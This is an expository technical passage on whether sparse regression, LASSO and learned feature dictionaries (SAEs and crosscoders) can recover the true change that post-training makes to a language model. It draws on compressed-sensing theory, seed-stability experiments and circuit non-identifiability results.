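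## When can sparse regression and feature dictionaries recover the true change?

Crosscoders and LASSO both fit data using as few parts as they can. Signal processing researchers have long studied whether the explanation with the fewest parts is the true one. They have a fairly complete answer for the easiest case, in which we already know the possible parts.

### A known dictionary

Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the m columns of a dictionary D be the latents' directions. The task is to find the code c, a list of m numbers, that has the fewest nonzero entries and satisfies

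x = Dc

When m is larger than n, infinitely many codes fit. The earlier two-weight model (n = 1, m = 2) even had two equally sparse solutions.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, explain when an activation has only one sparse code. Their condition uses the dictionary's spark, which is the size of the smallest set of columns that is linearly dependent, meaning that the columns sum to zero under some weights that are not all zero. If two different codes with k nonzero entries each gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would give zero. That can't happen if 2k is less than the spark. In the two-weight model the spark is 2, so the condition doesn't guarantee a unique code even with one nonzero entry.

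The spark is very hard to compute for a large dictionary. Coherence, written μ, is much easier, because it is just the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a code with k nonzero entries is the only one that sparse if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

To see why, suppose that a weighted sum of p unit-length columns is zero, and scale it so that the largest weight is 1. The other p − 1 columns must cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most μ of it. So (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, which means a dependent set has at least 1 + 1/μ columns.

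In the earlier example of superposition, the directions for red, green and blue had cosines of −1/2 with one another, so μ = 1/2 and the limit is 1.5. The guarantee covers one colour at a time and no more. Red and green together give exactly the same activation as −1 times blue, which is a sparser code and the wrong one. (SAEs don't allow negative activations, which would rule out this particular mistake.)

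Trying every combination of columns takes far too long when the dictionary is large. But Bruckstein and colleagues show that two fast methods always find the sparsest code under the same condition on k. One chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute values. The other adds one column at a time, always taking the column that most reduces the remaining error.

### The guarantee for the Gemma crosscoder

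The crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the activations, so each activation has 2,304 numbers. With so many directions in so few dimensions, some must be at an angle to others. The lowest coherence that any such dictionary can have is

√((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

A crosscoder uses one code for both models, so we can also stack the two activations into a list of 4,608 numbers, which leaves more room:

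| | One model's activation | Both activations stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in x | 2,304 | 4,608 |
| Latents | 73,728 | 73,728 |
| Lowest possible coherence | 0.0205 | 0.0143 |
| Active latents the guarantee covers | 24 | 35 |

The crosscoder has about 100 active latents per token, roughly three times as many as the guarantee covers even in the better case. Covering 100 active latents would require a coherence below 1/199. A dictionary of this size could reach that only if x had about 25,800 numbers.

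The table also assumes that the latents' directions are spread as evenly as geometry allows, although they aren't trained to be. If even one pair has a cosine of 1/3 or more, recovery is guaranteed only when a single latent is active. Such a pair almost certainly exists among 73,728 latents, several of which respond to harmful requests.

Reconstruction errors weaken the guarantee further. The BatchTopK crosscoder explains 87.6% of the variance in the activations, so x is only approximately equal to Dc. Bruckstein and colleagues give a bound on how wrong the sparsest code can then be. If both the true code and the recovered one reproduce x with an error of length at most δ, the distance between the two codes is at most

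2δ / √(1 − μ(2k − 1))

With 35 active latents and the lowest possible coherence, this is about 16 times δ. An error that large in the code could easily swap some latents for others.

Even when the sparsest code is unique, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a crosscoder will find it, because the crosscoder's encoder computes a code in one step instead of searching for the sparsest one. Researchers could check this by running one of the two search methods with the trained dictionary on the same activations and counting how often it picks the same latents as the encoder.

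### Typical cases are kinder

The coherence guarantee has to hold for every possible code, including those whose active latents are hardest to tell apart. Most codes are much easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues tested a random dictionary with 200 columns of 100 numbers. Its coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only codes with one nonzero entry. Yet both search methods reliably recovered random codes with up to 26 nonzero entries. For a random dictionary of this size, the sparsest code is unique if it has at most 50 nonzero entries.

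For large random dictionaries, choosing the code with the smallest sum of absolute values usually works as long as k is below about

n / (2 log(m/n))

where log is the natural logarithm. With the crosscoder's dimensions, that is about 330 latents for one model and 830 for the stacked pair. By this standard, 100 active latents is well within range. Requiring non-negative codes, as SAEs do, can help even more. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, cite a result that with a suitable dictionary, 2k + 1 numbers are enough to recover a non-negative code with k nonzero entries, which would be only 201 for 100 latents.

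A learned dictionary isn't random, and neither is the set of latents active on a token. For example, a request for a bomb recipe activates several latents for danger at once, and their directions are the most likely to be similar. The truth for a real crosscoder is therefore somewhere between the two calculations, but we can't determine where from either of them.

The restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao introduced in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005), looks at larger groups of columns instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level k if, for every code with at most k nonzero entries,

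(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for some small δ. In other words, the dictionary almost preserves the length of every sparse code. The difference between two codes with k nonzero entries has at most 2k, so if the property holds at level 2k with δ below 1, the difference can't vanish and the two codes must give different activations. With δ at most 0.41, the code with the smallest absolute sum is the sparsest one, and small errors in x cause only small errors in the code.

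*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that for random dictionaries with k active latents out of m, an activation width of order k log(m/k) is enough for restricted isometry. *Satisfying the Restricted Isometry Property with the Optimal Number of Rows* (2023) notes that no dictionary can satisfy it with less. For 100 active latents out of 73,728, k log(m/k) is about 660, well below the actual width of 2,304. But the 660 leaves out a constant factor, and Blanchard and colleagues found that the guarantees from restricted isometry are dramatically weaker than the typical-case results for random dictionaries. Nobody can check the property directly for the Gemma crosscoder either, because that would mean examining every set of 200 latents, and there are about 10⁵⁹⁸ such sets.

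These results come mostly from compressed sensing, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) describes as a new way of acquiring data from far fewer measurements. An engineer designing a scanner can choose random measurements because they have good guarantees, but an interpretability researcher has to work with the directions the model uses.

### When LASSO picks the wrong layer

LASSO, the other main branch of the field, minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

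Suppose that an outcome Y is exactly A + B, where A and B are uncorrelated measurements from two layers, each with variance one. A third layer, C, has no effect on Y but has a correlation of 0.6 with both A and B. With unlimited data and no noise, LASSO gives these coefficients:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

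C is the only layer that doesn't matter, yet every positive λ in the table gives it a nonzero coefficient. The largest λ selects C alone, which is as sparse as an answer can be.

The penalty shrinks the coefficients of A and B by λ, which leaves λA + λB unexplained. LASSO adds any variable whose covariance with this remainder is greater than λ. C's covariance with it is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ, so LASSO adds C.

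The general rule is the irrepresentable condition, which Peng Zhao and Bin Yu named in 2006. To check it, we regress an irrelevant variable on the variables that affect the outcome, then add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of each one whose variable lowers the outcome. LASSO can reliably exclude the irrelevant variable only if the total is between −1 and 1. Here it is 1.2, so more data won't help. If B lowered Y instead of raising it, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and LASSO could reliably exclude the irrelevant variable.

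Layer-by-layer regressions are a hard case for this rule, because neighbouring layers are so highly correlated. As an idealised example, suppose that post-training adds an independent shift of the same typical size at every layer, and that we measure the total shift along one direction. Layers 7 and 8 then have a correlation of √(7/8), or 0.94. If layers 7 and 9 both raise the outcome and layer 8 does nothing, the total for layer 8 is

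(√7 + √9) / (2√8) = 0.998

This barely satisfies the condition. With 80 examples, the sampling error in that total is roughly 0.03, so about half of such samples would violate the condition. Chaudhury's regression, which singled out layer 8, also had 80 examples. It used distances instead of shifts along one direction, so the figure of 0.998 doesn't apply exactly, but the margin is probably just as small.

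Checking the condition on the answer that LASSO returns doesn't help, because an answer with only one nonzero coefficient always passes. If LASSO selected only layer 8, for example, the total for any other layer would be its correlation with layer 8, which can't exceed 1. Repeating the regression on new data could reveal a selection caused by sampling error, but not the failure in the table, where LASSO would select C every time.

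### When the dictionary is learned too

A crosscoder has to learn D as well as c, which is harder because a different dictionary might explain the same activations with equally sparse codes. In 2006, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein gave conditions under which only one dictionary fits, up to the order and scale of its columns. Each example must use k latents, with k less than half the spark. Every set of k latents must appear together in more than k examples, with amounts that vary enough to rule out coincidences.

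A dictionary of 73,728 latents with 100 active at a time has more than 10³²⁸ possible sets of active latents, while the Gemma crosscoder was trained on 200 million tokens. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, so the dictionary might still be unique with much less data, though the theorem doesn't establish this. Interventions also required varied combinations, because two causes that always changed together looked like one.

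*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial example to show what happens when the conditions fail for part of a dictionary. Of the 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 were unrestricted and 20 lay in one plane. The team summed eight directions to make each activation, then trained SAEs on these activations from several random starting points.

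The SAEs found the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly every time, but a direction that one SAE learned in the plane reappeared in another only about 25% of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, and two active directions in the plane can be replaced by two others. The SAEs still found the plane. So a dictionary can be partly identifiable, with some latents determined individually and others only as a group.

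### Do different seeds find the same latents?

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, but researchers can train an SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

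On Pythia 160M, a small model, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared only 42% of them across training runs. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, they shared 30%. Latents matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so this wasn't a demanding test. Training more SAEs raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so one training run probably misses many interpretable concepts.

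Earlier results had suggested more agreement across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. Those SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement when they tested L1 SAEs. Larger dictionaries agreed less, as did SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once, which is the direction we would expect from sparse-recovery theory.

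Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 SAEs of 16,384 latents each, trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they measured how many of the other SAEs contained a similar direction. The average was about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared several kinds of SAE:

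| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

(TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each token, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.)

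The unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them hurt reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency.

As the team increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that a shortage of data isn't the main problem. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of it comes from subspaces that an SAE can divide in several equally good ways, like the plane in their artificial example.

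They have some evidence for this. The unstable directions from one SAE occupied much the same subspace as those from another, and a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on the others. But the subspace's effective rank was around 60% of the activation's dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The team acknowledge that other causes may also contribute.

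Comparing SAEs across seeds can also catch problems that human-readable descriptions miss. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply. A latent that has a plausible description but never reappears under other seeds is therefore weak evidence of anything in the model.

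A latent that reappears across seeds may still be wrong, because a bias in the loss affects every run in the same way. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible in the table, yet L1 crosscoders produced thousands of false chat-only latents.

Training more crosscoders would show which of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma reappear. If they behaved like the BatchTopK latents in GPT-2, about 70 would reappear in nearly every run and about 13 in almost none. They might reappear more reliably than that because chat-only latents tend to be active often, or less reliably because the crosscoder's dictionary is larger. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several SAEs and kept the most stable. After brief training, the resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The same procedure might give a more dependable list of chat-only latents.

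### From latents to mechanisms

Even if training produced the same dictionary every time, that wouldn't establish how the model uses its latents, and many explanations could remain possible. In a tiny XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 logic-gate interpretations each, for a total of around 45,500 explanations.

When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't identify a single explanation, and the team doubt that sparsity should decide, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

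Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of valid circuits, for up to four tasks. Perhaps a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. A language model performs far more than four tasks, which gives some reason to hope that it has fewer valid circuits. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. If at least one circuit in the earlier layers works, the whole network has at least that many.

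### Estimating only the difference

Each method so far has assumed that the model's activations or circuits are sparse. But our question is whether the change from post-training is sparse, and a change can be sparse even if both models are complicated. Statisticians who study genes have the same problem when they look for interactions that differ between healthy and diseased cells, because neither network of interactions is simple.

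Sihai Dave Zhao, Tony Cai and Hongzhe Li proposed a solution in 2014. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariance matrices of the same variables under two conditions, and let Ω₁ and Ω₂ be their inverses, the precision matrices. For variables with a joint normal distribution, a zero in a precision matrix means that two variables are unrelated once we know all the others. The difference Δ = Ω₂ − Ω₁ satisfies

Σ₁ΔΣ₂ = Σ₁ − Σ₂

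because Σ₁Ω₂Σ₂ = Σ₁ and Σ₁Ω₁Σ₂ = Σ₂. This equation doesn't contain Ω₁ or Ω₂. We can therefore look for the Δ with the smallest sum of absolute values that approximately satisfies it, without ever estimating either network.

With 1,000 variables, for example, there are 499,500 pairs. Estimating two dense networks and subtracting one from the other would leave errors in every pair, which could hide 20 real differences. The direct method only has to find those 20 differences. It still needs a condition much like low coherence, so variables that are too strongly correlated remain a problem.

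Yuhao Wang, Chandler Squires and colleagues extended the idea to causal graphs in 2018. They assume that relationships are linear and that the order of causes is the same in both datasets. Their method removes a connection from the list of possible changes if some regression gives it the same coefficient in both datasets. Suppose that refusal depends on danger and politeness, and that training strengthens only the link from danger. Regressing refusal on both variables gives the same coefficient for politeness before and after training, so the method removes the politeness link from the list and keeps the danger link.

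### What a version for neural networks would need

In some ways a language model is easier to study than a cell. The order of its layers gives the order of causes, and researchers can run any text through the model as it was before and after post-training. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, shows how a small change in each number of an activation would affect a chosen output, so researchers don't have to estimate the connections from correlations. They could do this for both models and subtract one set of effects from the other.

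These methods lack a suitable set of variables. A crosscoder's latents are unsuitable as they stand because each has a single activation for both models, so there is no difference in activity to compare. The number of latents is also a problem. Let g be the list of effects that each of the 2,304 numbers in the activation has on some output. The effect of a latent with direction d is then g · d. If training changes g at all, a latent's effect stays exactly the same only if d is at right angles to the change. In a dictionary with no special alignments, this can be true of at most 2,303 latents. The effects of at least 71,425 of the 73,728 latents would therefore change, however simple the training was.

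A sparse difference is possible in principle only if the variables are linearly independent, which limits them to 2,304 in this model. They would also have to mean the same thing in both models, and researchers would have to choose them before looking at the difference. Stable latents might be a reasonable place to start, since there is some evidence that they aren't accidents of one training run. Even with these variables, if a missing concept affects two of them, a change in that concept would look like a change in the connection between the two.

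Even with good variables, few differences would be exactly zero, because training in full precision moves nearly every weight. The method would need a threshold below which a difference doesn't count. One way to set it is to post-train the same base model twice on the same data with different seeds and measure how much the connections differ between the two chat models.
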